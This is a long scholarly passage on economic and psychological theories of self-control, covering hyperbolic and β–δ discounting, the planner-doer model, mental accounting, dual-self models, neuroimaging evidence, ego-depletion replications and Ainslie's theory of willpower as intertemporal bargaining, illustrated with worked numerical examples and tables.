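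The share of American families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16 per cent in 1970 to 54 per cent in 1989. Personal saving averaged 7.3 per cent of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3 per cent over the next ten years. The timing fits the model, but this is one episode with other possible causes. People also buy houses to live in and pensions for the tax relief. Laibson (2015) called the demand for pure commitment a problematic prediction, because little of it is visible in the economy. The model fits better with a pattern in Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart*, which describes his later simulations of people who pay very high interest on credit cards while earning much less on long-term, illiquid investments.

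### More than one solution

A game can have several equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which every self does the best it can given what the others will do. The model then doesn't predict a single course of action. This can happen even with four Saturdays. If the cost of missing the third film is 6.5 instead of 8, the sophisticated person on the third Saturday is exactly indifferent between writing the report and waiting. If they would write, the second Saturday's self waits, so the first Saturday's self faces a cost of 3 now or 3.25 later and writes at once. If they would wait, the report gets written on the second Saturday. O'Donoghue and Rabin remove the problem by assuming that an indifferent person acts, and they point out that exact ties are rare.

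The difficulty is more serious when there is no last date, because backward reasoning has nowhere to start and a self's choice can depend on how it expects later selves to respond. Every self giving in can be an equilibrium, and so can every self holding out, if each expects that one lapse would lead all later selves to give in. Laibson proved that his savings game has exactly one equilibrium when it has an end and income doesn't vary too widely. For the endless version, he uses the limit of the finite games' equilibria as the games get longer.

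That choice is convenient but hard to defend as psychology, because it assumes that people reason back from a date that never comes. In other work, on saving with no illiquid asset, Laibson found many equilibria, some better than others for every self, and suggested that this multiplicity might be a model of willpower. Ainslie's account of personal rules builds on the same possibility. Laibson accepted that nobody had explained how a person would reach one equilibrium rather than another.

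### Whose welfare counts

O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who gets fat from eating crisps. This person may have a self-control problem, or may enjoy crisps enough to accept the weight. The behaviour is the same, but the person buys too many crisps in the first case and the right amount in the second. To judge whether the person buys too many, an economist needs a standard for their welfare, but their selves at different dates disagree about what is best.

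The rule that every self must agree often gives no answer, as in the burger case. When the naive coupon-holder sees the third film instead of the fourth, the selves on the first, second and fourth Saturdays would all rather have waited. But the self on the third Saturday prefers 8 now to 13 next week, so the rule cannot rank the two choices.

O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore prefer a long-run criterion. They imagine a date before the first Saturday, when the person has nothing to decide yet. From that date, β reduces the value of every film equally, so 13 is better than 8 and 8 is better than 3. They say this criterion reflects how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future.

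A critic can object that nobody ever occupies this earlier date, and that judging choices from it favours planning over enjoyment. O'Donoghue and Rabin reply that their main results hardly depend on it. Every self is worse off when the naive person writes the report on the fourth Saturday instead of the second. Every self would also have preferred the fourth film to the one the sophisticated person chose. The long-run criterion matters in the remaining cases, where one self gains at the expense of the others.

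In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid choosing between the selves by using only people's choices. Roughly, they rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim has since described this approach as defining welfare by choice instead of by well-being. It never overrules a person's choices, but it often leaves options unranked. The sophisticated coupon-holder takes the first film when they can't commit and buys a ticket for the fourth when they can, so neither film ranks above the other. The rule that every self must agree does rank the fourth film above the first.

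The criterion becomes weaker still when decisions are frequent, because a long enough series of slightly tempting offers can lead a sophisticated person from a large, distant reward to a small immediate one, as in the 25-week example. If β is 0.95 and the person decides every day, the criterion is sure to favour a reward 30 days away over an immediate one only if it is more than 4.6 times as large. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, such as counting only the choices people make in advance. That would put the fourth film first, but an economist who did this would have to justify ignoring the choices people make on the day.

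## The person as a planner and a doer

A change of mind does not by itself show which preference a person should protect. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) imagine a man who prefers fish for dinner when it is three in the afternoon but prefers meat at dinner time. If he foresees this change while shopping, Strotz's account gives him no reason to buy one rather than the other. He should buy the fish only if he regards the afternoon preference as the right one. A man who always orders too much once he is hungry and can smell the kitchen trusts his afternoon judgment, so it makes sense for him to phone in his order at three.

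Shefrin and Thaler described a person as an organisation with one planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a separate doer for each date, who cares only about that date. Thaler proposed the idea in a 1977 draft, and he and Shefrin published their joint model in 1981. They regarded Strotz's selves as a system of doers with no planner, though Strotz's doers are less selfish than theirs. Because the planner and the current doer exist at the same time, a person in this model can be in conflict with themselves now, as well as with their future selves.

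### Rules and guilt

Each doer controls spending on its own date and always wants to spend more. The planner's utility depends on the utilities of all the doers. The person has a fixed lifetime income and can borrow against it, so an unrestrained first doer would spend all of it.

The planner has two ways to keep the doer from overspending. It can impose a rule that limits what the doer is able to spend, such as an annuity that fixes the amount for each date, or a ban on borrowing. Or it can change what the doer wants and leave the choice to the doer. Shefrin and Thaler represent this second method by a number, θ, which they suggest thinking of as guilt. More guilt makes spending less pleasant, so the doer prefers to stop sooner. They assume that guilt always reduces enjoyment, so the planner cannot make the doer both content with less and happier.

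Suppose someone has 100 units of money to spend over two days. Each day's enjoyment is the square root of the amount spent, and the planner cares about the two-day total. Guilt subtracts θ for every unit spent, so a doer who spends c enjoys √c − θc. The doer stops at c = 1/(4θ²), where guilt cancels half the enjoyment. The planner therefore chooses the first day's spending to maximize ½√c + √(100 − c), which gives c = 20. The second day needs no guilt, because there is no later doer to save for.

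| Method | Spent on day 1 | Spent on day 2 | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Guilt on day 1 | 20 | 80 | 11.2 |
| A rule that locks away half | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

Guilt is better than no control, but it makes the person save more than is ideal, because money spent guiltily gives only half the pleasure. The rule works better than either guilt or no control, but the example leaves out its drawbacks. Somebody may have to enforce the rule, often for a fee, and a person who has locked money away can't use it in an emergency.

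### The bank owner and the employee

Shefrin and Thaler compared self-control to a problem that firms have. Suppose the owner of a bank decides on loans himself, using a credit-scoring program and an interview. The interviews take time, but they improve his decisions enough to be worth it. If he then hires an employee who judges applicants just as well, he may do better to drop the interviews and rely on the program, because the employee does not keep the profits and may become careless, lazy or dishonest. Economists call the profit lost in this way an agency cost. Shefrin and Thaler argued that people choose between rules and discretion to keep a similar cost down, and that they use the same methods as firms.

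| Method | In the bank | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Lend by credit score alone | A pension plan with no way out |
| Limited discretion | The employee may overrule the score only in borderline cases | No borrowing, except for a house or a car |
| Removing some decisions | No loans to the employee's relatives | An empty refrigerator |
| Monitoring | Checks on a random sample of loans | Weighing and counting everything one eats |
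| Changing the rewards | Pay that depends on the loan department's profits | A drug that makes a drinker sick |
| Changing attitudes | Profit-sharing | Treating saving as a goal in itself |

Self-imposed rules could explain some odd financial behaviour. Many students did not take subsidised loans at 3 per cent, though they could have made a sure gain by putting the money in a savings account. Other people borrowed against their own savings at a higher rate than the savings earned. The students may have had a rule against borrowing, and the savers a rule against running down savings. A rule can also spare people the effort of deciding, but people join savings schemes expecting to save more than they otherwise would. Shefrin and Thaler gave the example of Christmas clubs, which people join to put money aside for presents.

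The match between firms and people supports Thaler and Shefrin's model less strongly than they claimed, since Strotz's sophisticated consumer would also want a pension plan or an empty refrigerator.

The model also implies that a compulsory pension should raise total saving, because it spares the planner the effort of restraint. Phillip Cagan found in 1965 that American households with a pension also saved more in other ways, but Alicia Munnell reworked the same data and found no significant difference. People who like saving may also choose employers that offer pensions. Raj Chetty and colleagues later found in Danish records that automatic contributions neither displaced other saving nor increased debt. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, cites these results as support for the model. But Chetty's team attributed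 them to passivity, classing about 85 per cent of people as savers who do not react when contributions change. That would explain the results without a planner or a doer.

### Three mental accounts

In the standard life-cycle theory of saving, a household adds up its income, assets and expected earnings, and spreads the total over its remaining years. Thaler once won 300 dollars in a football pool and was deciding whether to spend it on a case of champagne or on dinner and a play in New York. His son, who had studied the theory, congratulated him on being able to spread the money over his life by spending an extra 20 dollars a year.

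In *Unfinished Business* (2020), Shefrin describes temptation and mental accounting as parts that the 1981 planner-doer model had yet to work out. *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1988) added both. It divides a household's wealth into three mental accounts, for current income, current assets and future income, and assumes that the temptation to spend is greatest for current income and least for future income. The more tempting the account, the more willpower the planner needs to keep the doer from spending it.

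An extra 1,000 dollars of pay should therefore raise spending more than a 1,000-dollar rise in the value of someone's savings, which should raise it more than an extra 1,000 dollars of future earnings. Life-cycle theory predicts the same small increase in all three cases. Shefrin and Thaler also predicted that people would treat a lump-sum bonus differently from regular pay, even when they fully expected the bonus. People would spend more of an inheritance if it came in cash than in shares, and more if it came in shares than as a house. They would also spend more out of dividends than out of a rise in the share price.

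Shefrin and Thaler had not tested their predictions about inheritances and dividends. In 2007, Malcolm Baker, Stefan Nagel and Jeffrey Wurgler tested the dividend prediction with American survey and brokerage data, and found that investors were far more likely to spend dividends than capital gains.

Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, adds an entry fee, a fixed mental penalty for drawing on an account, however small the amount. With this fee, someone who normally pays off their credit card every month will either borrow nothing or borrow a substantial amount, not just one dollar.

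Evidence for mental accounts does not necessarily support the idea of a doer. Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro, in a study cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, found that when the price of petrol halved in 2008, the shift from regular to premium was 14 times what a standard model of demand predicted. Drivers seem to have kept a separate budget for petrol. But few people need a budget to protect them from premium petrol, and the Academy describes mental accounts mainly as a way for people with limited attention to simplify their finances. A person with no inner conflict could keep such accounts. Shefrin and Thaler's distinctive claim is that some accounts are more tempting to spend from than others.

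### When restraint has a price

Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2004, published 2006) made the idea more exact. Its long-run self and short-run selves get the same utility from the present, but the short-run selves ignore the future. In each period the long-run self first decides how far to alter the short-run self's preferences, at a cost to both, and then the short-run self acts. Because the short-run self only responds, the long-run self in effect chooses the action and bears the cost, so the game has the same solution as one person maximising the discounted sum of utility minus the cost of self-control. In the simplest version, that cost is γ times the gap in utility between the most tempting option and the chosen one. This is close to Gul and Pesendorfer's single ranking with temptation.

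A consumer with logarithmic utility who lives off a stock of wealth saves a share δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of it each period, where δ is the discount factor and γ measures how hard self-control is. If δ is 0.9, the consumer saves 90 per cent of their wealth when self-control takes no effort (γ = 0) and 82 per cent when γ is 1.

Fudenberg and Levine then add a bank and a nightclub. There is nothing to buy at the bank, so the long-run self can decide how much cash to take out without needing self-control. At the nightclub the person spends all of that cash, as planned. If they unexpectedly receive more cash there, the equations imply that they will spend all of it as long as it is no more than γ times the cash they brought. With 300 dollars in their pocket and a γ of 0.35, they will spend any windfall up to 105 dollars and save part of a larger one. If the same 105 dollars had gone into their bank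 account, they would have saved most of it.

The nightclub model also addresses a puzzle about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin described. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 105. In standard theory, someone who refuses that bet at every level of wealth below 350,000 dollars must also, with wealth of 340,000 dollars, refuse an even chance of losing 4,000 or gaining 635,670, though hardly anyone would refuse that. In the nightclub model, people judge the small bet against the cash in their pocket and the large one against their wealth, so they can turn down the first and accept the second. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the β–δ model, given the same bank, makes identical predictions here. They claim that their own version has the advantages of giving one solution where the β–δ model often has several and of being able to account for what happens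 when people are busy.

In a 1999 study of how being mentally busy affects choice, Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked students to memorise a number of either two or seven digits and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the desserts were in front of them, 63 per cent of the students memorising seven digits chose the cake, against 41 per cent of those memorising two. When students chose from photographs, the difference largely disappeared.

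To explain why people who are remembering a seven-digit number are more likely to choose cake over salad, Fudenberg and Levine let the cost of self-control rise more than proportionally with effort. Suppose the cost is the square of total effort, resisting the cake takes 2 units, and remembering the number takes 3. Resisting costs 4 for someone with nothing to remember. For someone already remembering the number, it adds 16, because the total cost rises from 9 to 25. If the salad's long-run benefit is worth 10, the first person eats salad and the second eats cake. But Fudenberg and Levine used the experiment to choose the shape of the cost, so it can't also count as a test of their model. Letting the cost rise this way also breaks one of the axioms that Gul and Pesendorfer's single ranking needs.

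Benhabib and Bisin (2002), in *Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, keeping a savings goal in mind takes attention, so people resist large temptations but give in to an impulse whenever the loss would be too small to justify that attention. Busy people give in more often and also set less ambitious goals.

### One value signal or two

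According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Shefrin and Thaler noted in 1988 that one could think of the planner as the prefrontal cortex, which handles long-run planning, and the doer as the limbic system, an older set of structures involved in emotion and desire. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen reported brain scans that seemed to show such a split.

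McClure and colleagues scanned 14 Princeton students who were choosing between a smaller, sooner Amazon gift certificate and a larger, later one, worth between 5 and 40 dollars. In some choices the sooner certificate came the same day, and in others both came weeks later. Parts of the limbic system and nearby regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, responded more when a same-day certificate was available. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions responded to all the choices alike. When a same-day certificate was available, students tended to choose the later one if the lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were relatively more active. The researchers linked the first group of regions to β and the second to δ.

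A simpler explanation of the result is that the brain has one valuation system. People value a certificate more if it comes today, so that system would respond more to choices that included a same-day certificate.

In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher published a study that could distinguish between these explanations. Ten people chose repeatedly between 20 dollars immediately and a larger sum, up to 110 dollars, after a delay of six hours to 180 days. The immediate option never changed, so any change in brain activity had to come from the delayed one. Kable and Glimcher worked out each person's discount function from their choices and compared it with activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex. If these regions belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen more steeply with delay than the person's own valuation did. Instead,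 it matched how much each person valued the delayed money, whether that person was patient or impatient.

Both samples were very small, but later work has mostly favoured a single value signal. In a 2010 follow-up, Kable and Glimcher found that activity in the same regions did not depend on whether an immediate reward was present. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned 37 dieters as they chose between foods. A single region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, tracked the value of the food in dieters with good and poor self-control alike. In those with good self-control, the signal also reflected how healthy the food was, and a lateral prefrontal region was more active when they resisted temptation.

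The left lateral prefrontal cortex does seem to affect choice. In a 2010 study, Bernd Figner and colleagues disrupted it with magnetic pulses, and people more often chose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. The pulses did not change how attractive people rated the rewards, or how they chose when both rewards were delayed. These results suggest that the brain has a single valuation process, which something else can influence. This is somewhat like a planner acting on a doer, but it does not support the idea that the brain values immediate and delayed rewards in two separate systems.

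### Does willpower run out?

If self-control takes effort, using it now might leave less of it for later. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource, and called its exhaustion ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, students who had eaten radishes and resisted chocolate gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had been free to eat the chocolate lasted about 19. A 2010 review of 198 tests estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough argued in 2014 that journals' preference for positive results had inflated that figure, and that the true effect might be zero.

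Many laboratories then repeated the test, using methods fixed in advance. In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported an effect of 0.04 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15) among 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the tiring task, responding to words containing the letter e, had not first built up a habit for people to override. Vohs then led a second project, which used two other procedures with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. In 2021 her team reported an effect of 0.06, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as under the effect the organisers had expected. A third project, led by Junhua Dang and also published in 2021, found a statistically significant effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. With an effect that size, a person who had just exerted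 self-control would do worse than one who had not about 53 times in 100.

These projects used short laboratory tasks, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a week of night shifts. They do make it unlikely that a few minutes of restraint noticeably weakens the next attempt. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that their original model was too sensitive to the exact timing of decisions. They addressed this partly by adding a mental resource that reflects how much self-control the person has used recently. The replications offer little support for that addition. The prediction about busy people is separate because it concerns two tasks done at once rather than one after the other.

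### Reading the model "as if"

Shefrin and Thaler always wrote that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences, and in 1988 they said they did not believe that planners and doers literally exist. Thaler, in an article for Chicago Booth, likewise presents the model as a descriptive theory for predicting what people do. Shefrin goes further in his 2025 chapter, where he describes the framework as neurologically based and places the doer's impulses in the limbic system.

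On the modest reading, the brain scans don't count against the planner-doer model, because its predictions about dividends, bonuses and pensions concern spending and have to be tested with data about spending. Fudenberg and Levine say that one can equally read their own model as a single self whose behaviour comes from two interacting subsystems. But someone who takes the modest reading can't cite brain scans in the model's favour either, and has to accept that a model with one self might predict the same behaviour, as Gul and Pesendorfer's does for much of it.

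The "as if" reading causes more trouble for advice and policy. Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein recommend nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, that make people better off "as judged by themselves". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says this is best interpreted as the planner's judgment. Robert Sugden and his co-authors object that such policies assume a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell and try to satisfy that agent's preferences. If the planner is only a device in an economist's equations, its preferences carry no special authority, and the question of the fish and the meat arises again. The man who orders too much can answer it because he himself thinks his afternoon judgment is better, but O'Donoghue and Rabin's crisp-eater who happily accepts the weight has no such judgment to go by.

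The equations also allow the planner's strength, θ, to be high or low, but they don't explain why guilt restrains one person and not another, or why the same person can resist one day and not the next. Ainslie, who rejects the idea of a separate faculty of will, looks for the explanation in what people expect of their own later choices.

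## Willpower as a bargain between present and future motives

The psychiatrist George Ainslie tries to explain self-control by hyperbolic discounting alone, without assuming an inner planner or a store of strength. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that a person's options are all compared on a single scale, expected reward discounted for delay, and that the person chooses whichever has the most value at that moment. A person may have a lasting interest in staying sober and another in getting drunk tonight. These interests share some goals and conflict over others, and in his account no separate faculty of will decides between them.

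An interest can be short-term relative to one competing interest and long-term relative to another. Someone who plots revenge on a colleague is giving in to an impulse if they also want a peaceful office, but the plot will fail unless they resist the urge to strike too early. Ainslie therefore doubts that "planner" and "doer" name two fixed parts of a person.

Ainslie wants to explain how someone can face a temptation, know what they will give up by refusing it, and refuse anyway. Strotz's sophisticated consumer avoids the temptation by removing the option beforehand. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self resists it by giving up some utility, but Ainslie objects that their model doesn't explain what keeps the short-run self from taking over. His own explanation starts with the effect of adding up many similar choices.

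### Adding up the weeks

In the running example, a hyperbolic chooser with k = 1 per day takes 5 units today over 12 units in two days, because the 12 units are worth only 4 today. Suppose the same choice recurs every week, and the person has to decide for several weeks at once.

| Weeks decided together | Take the 5 units every time | Wait for the 12 units every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
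| 2 | 5.63 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 5.96 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 6.41 |
| 10 | 6.88 | 7.99 |

Only this week's 5 units are close enough to tempt, and they are worth 1 unit more today than the larger reward that comes later. Next week's smaller and larger rewards are worth 0.63 and 1.20 today, so waiting is worth more, as it is in every later week. Over the next three weeks, waiting gains 0.58, 0.37 and 0.27, a total of 1.22, which exceeds this week's loss of 1. Someone choosing for all four weeks together therefore prefers to wait.

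Bundling choices never reverses an exponential discounter's preference. The impatient chooser with δ = 0.6 values the 12 units at 4.32 on the day, against 5 for the smaller reward. Moving both rewards a week further away multiplies both values by 0.028. Over four weeks together, the smaller rewards total 5.14 and the larger ones 4.44, which is the same ratio as before, and adding more weeks would not change it.

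Ainslie argues that bundling rewards does less for a β–δ chooser than for a hyperbolic one. In his example, ten rewards of 10 units arrive ten days apart, starting in ten days, and both curves are set so that the first reward alone is worth 1. The whole series is then worth 3.08 on the hyperbolic curve but 1.11 on the exponential part of the β–δ curve. That small exponential total depends on a steep δ of 0.794 a day. The β–δ chooser in the first section's table, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, switches as soon as two weeks are bundled, at 6.20 against 7.18. With β = 0.6 and Ainslie's δ, no number of bundled weeks changes the choice. Ainslie accepts that bundling can work for a β–δ chooser who is already patient about the long run. But he argues that we are born impatient, so a theory of self-control ought to explain that patience rather than assume it.

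### Bundles in the laboratory

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on undergraduates in 2001. They first used an auction to find the smallest sooner sum that each student strictly preferred to a larger later one. Some students then made five choices between those sums, several days apart, while others made one choice that fixed all five. Ainslie reports that a much larger proportion chose the later money when they decided all five at once, and that the same thing happened with slices of pizza.

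In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso let rats choose between a small amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later, at values where the rats were close to indifferent between the two. Like people, the animals chose the larger amount more often when one choice covered the next three trials. Ainslie thinks this rules out culture or sophisticated reasoning as the cause of the effect.

These results count against exponential discounting, but a β–δ chooser with a patient δ would have produced them too. The experimenter also enforced the bundles, so a student who had fixed all five choices couldn't go back on the last four, as people in ordinary life usually can.

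Kirby and Guastello's third group was closer to ordinary life. These students chose freely each time, but were told that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every later time. Their patience fell between that of the other two groups. In 2010 Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, including Ainslie, used a similar design with students, half of them smokers. The smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series, and also when the experimenters only suggested that their current choice predicted later ones. The non-smokers did not change, perhaps because they were already restraining themselves. The evidence that this works for free choices is thin, since students may take such an instruction as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Ainslie himself has described the results as not dramatic.

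### Just this once

Taking the 5 units today and waiting every week after that is a better plan than either column of the table for someone who can choose afresh every week. The four-week values below depend on what the person does today and in the three later weeks.

| | Will wait in later weeks | Will give in in later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait today | 6.41 | 5.19 |
| Give in today | 7.41 | 6.19 |

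Giving in today is worth 1 unit more than resisting, whatever happens later. But if every week's self reasons this way, the person ends up with 6.19 rather than 6.41. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

Two people who play the game repeatedly can keep each other cooperating, because a player who defects can expect punishment in the next round. The analogy fails for a person's present and future selves. Next week's self has no motive to punish today's self, and couldn't do it anyway, because today's self will have eaten the cake and gone.

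Ainslie argues that the threat of losing confidence in oneself, rather than punishment by a future self, deters lapses. A recovering alcoholic who takes one drink will find it harder to believe that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason to refuse the next drink. She therefore treats today's choice as a test case for later ones. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because her forecast of her own behaviour helps determine that behaviour. He calls the resulting truce among her present and expected future motives intertemporal bargaining. He compares it to the way countries, without a world government to stop them, have avoided using a single nuclear weapon for fear that nuclear war would become general.

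In a commentary on Ainslie's later work, Sam Maglio and Hal Hershfield objected that a game without retaliation isn't a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, agreed that it isn't the classical one, but described a game he had used to show that the same logic applies without retaliation. People in a room take turns choosing between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everybody. With thirty players, each gets 3 dollars if they all choose the ten cents. Nobody can punish an earlier player, but everyone can watch the choices and guess what later players will do. The ten cents is worth choosing only if you expect later players to choose it too.

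John Monterosso devised a thought experiment that isolates the role of the forecast. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, the cigarette seems harmless. She may as well smoke in both cases, which correspond to the two columns of the table above, where giving in is worth 1 unit more whichever way the later weeks are fixed. She has a reason to refuse only if she thinks her future smoking depends on what she does today.

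The chance of later patience has to depend quite heavily on today's choice. In the four-week case, the later weeks are worth 2.41 if the person waits in them and 1.19 if not, a difference of 1.22 units, while giving in now gains 1 unit. Waiting now is therefore worthwhile only if giving in would lower the chance of later patience by at least 82 percentage points. With ten weeks at stake, a drop of 47 points is enough. So a resolution is easier to keep when the person sees that a long run of choices depends on it.

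As in any game between selves with no end date, the same incentives can support either abstinence or indulgence. Ainslie accepts that his theory therefore cannot predict a unique choice from someone's incentives, as economists usually want a model to do. He thinks this limit reflects how people are.

### Rules, loopholes and side effects

A personal rule states which choices count as test cases. Under the rule "I don't drink", every drink is one. The rule holds only while the person believes in it, so someone under temptation has a strong incentive to find a reason why today is different. They might exempt New Year's Eve, then a birthday, then a friend's birthday, then Saturdays. A really good excuse does no harm, because the person can take the drink without expecting to drink more in future, but a run of weak excuses destroys the expectation that made abstaining worthwhile. On this account,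 people rationalise because they are bargaining, and they would need no excuse if today's choice had no bearing on later ones.

A rule is easier to defend when it follows what Ainslie calls a bright line, a boundary that leaves no room for argument, such as the one between some smoking and none. Dieters have no such line, because they have to eat something and one diet looks much like another. Ainslie points out that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recover, while only about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. These figures fit his account, but hunger caused by weight loss could produce the same difference without any bargaining.

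Rules also make a lapse more damaging. Clinicians have found that alcoholics, dieters and smokers often lose control suddenly after a single slip, and call this the abstinence violation effect. Ainslie's *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013) cites a 1977 experiment in which alcoholics received either an alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing they had drunk alcohol led to craving, but the alcohol itself did not, although many drinkers blame the chemical effect of the first drink for their relapses.

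Ainslie calls an addict bankrupt when she has broken every promise she can think of. She still responds to incentives but has no credible deal left to offer herself, and he thinks this is why threats of punishment so often fail. He explains the advice of Alcoholics Anonymous in the same way. Telling members that they are helpless against drink rules out clever exceptions, and asking for sobriety one day at a time restarts the bargaining with a promise small enough to believe.

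In a milder form of this retreat, a person gives up on one kind of situation, which protects her other resolutions. A student who loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class may conclude that she can't speak in class. Failures there then stop counting against her courage elsewhere. People can also protect a rule by not noticing that they have broken it.

The opposite danger is compulsion. Someone who isn't sure whether they will later see today's choice as a lapse has a reason to leave a wide margin of safety. If they fear their impulses enough, they start to count a narrower margin as a lapse too, and the rule becomes stricter. The philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures, reviewing Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, lists rigidity, self-deception and a dulled appetite among the drawbacks that Ainslie attributes to willpower. For example, a miser may follow a rule about saving so faithfully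 that they never spend the money.

### Does today's choice cause tomorrow's?

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected to this account of willpower in 1999. Abstaining today may be good evidence that I will abstain tomorrow, but it doesn't follow that it will cause me to. Similarly, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't prevent rain. If today's choice doesn't affect my later one, refusing a drink only gives me encouraging evidence, and I could have had the drink without changing what I do later.

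In Ainslie's theory, a lapse today can cause a lapse next week by changing what the person expects of their later selves. Next week's self will remember what today's self did, form an expectation about the weeks to come, and weigh that expectation in its own choice. In the four-week table, a person has something to lose by giving in only if they expect their later selves to wait.

Scott-Kakures thinks Bratman's worry survives this reply. Tomorrow I will face the same bottle with the same reasons for and against drinking. If I abstain because I abstained yesterday, I seem to be predicting what I will do when I should be deciding. He asks whether bargaining alone can give someone a rational basis for expecting to keep abstaining. The difficulty is that believing a lapse to be ruinous makes it ruinous, so someone who could sincerely shrug it off would collect the 7.41 units.

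One way out is to suppose that people learn something about themselves from today's choice. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a formal model on this idea in 2004. They accept Ainslie's view of rules but use β–δ discounting, and they assume that people are unsure how strong their own present bias is. In the model, people later forget how a temptation felt and remember only what they did, so they have to judge their willpower from their record, much as they would judge somebody else's.

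Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a resolution takes 6 units of effort today and brings a benefit of 10 later. A strong person, with β = 0.9, values the benefit at 9 and carries on. A weak person, with β = 0.5, values it at 5 and would give up if today's choice had no effect on tomorrow's. Now suppose the person thinks they are equally likely to be strong or weak, and will try again tomorrow only if they still think they are at least as likely to be strong as weak. Another attempt is worth 4 units to a weak person, even though they may not finish it, and β reduces that to 2 today. Holding out is then worth 5 + 2 = 7, more than the 6 units of effort it takes. The weak person holds out to protect their good opinion of themselves. Since strong and weak people both hold out, doing so does not change that opinion, while a lapse would show that they are weak.

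This gives a clear answer to Scott-Kakures, because past behaviour does carry information about future behaviour. It also explains why confidence helps. People who are already certain they are weak have no reputation to lose, so they give in, like Ainslie's bankrupt addict. Bénabou and Tirole show that the same concern for reputation can lead people to adopt rules that are too strict, such as those of the miser or the workaholic.

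Ainslie considers the forgetting in Bénabou and Tirole's model a roundabout way to reach a result that hyperbolic discounting gives directly. But their model explains why a person should treat one lapse as typical of them, which his leaves open. It also assumes that people are still learning their own tastes, which seems implausible for someone who has smoked for thirty years.

### Suppression, resolve and habit

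Ainslie used to treat willpower and bargaining as the same thing. In a 2021 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he distinguished two kinds of willpower, resolve and suppression. He compared a person under temptation to a minority in a legislature trying to save an unpopular measure. The minority can attach the measure to a larger and more popular bill, much as resolve ties today's choice to a larger set of rewards. Or, while it has the floor, it can refuse to let its opponents speak, much as suppression keeps the person from reconsidering.

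When Ainslie rewarded pigeons with grain for not pecking a key, some suppressed the urge by pecking the wall beside it or turning around until the time was up. In people, suppression takes effort and seldom lasts, because sooner or later they ask whether it is worth it. Most laboratory studies of willpower, including the ego-depletion experiments, have tested suppression, because experimenters can't easily give people a resolution that matters to them.

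A resolution takes little effort to keep when the person has no doubt about keeping it. Reuven Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath have little craving on that day and strong cravings on others. Flight attendants who smoke show the same pattern in the air. This is hard to reconcile with models like Gul and Pesendorfer's, in which the disutility of refusing an available temptation depends on how tempting it is. A defender could reply that a cigarette forbidden by religious law or airline rules is not really available.

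Several psychologists now recommend good habits as an easier alternative to willpower. Ainslie replies that they confuse routines with bargains. Driving the usual way to work is a routine, and a week on another road doesn't disrupt it. But a few missed days without an excuse can end a habit of daily running, even after years of practice. He concludes that the running was a bargain all along, and felt automatic only because the person had stopped contesting it.

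*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed a range of objections to Ainslie's theory. *Willpower is overrated* notes that studies of daily life differ on how often resisting temptation works, and that in some of them it succeeded less than half the time. Ainslie replied that the good habits through which people reach their goals are the product of earlier resolve. That reply would make the theory hard to refute if he counted every useful habit as resolve, but his test of the missed days at least allows that a habit may be mere routine.

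Massin and Gauchot (2021) argue in *Resolve is always effortful* that thinking of a choice as a member of a category always takes some work. Ainslie replied that the work is often trivial. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, argues that the theory leaves out how people recognise a temptation and pick the right method for it. Ainslie granted that people choose among methods, but thought much of the work happens without deliberate choice.

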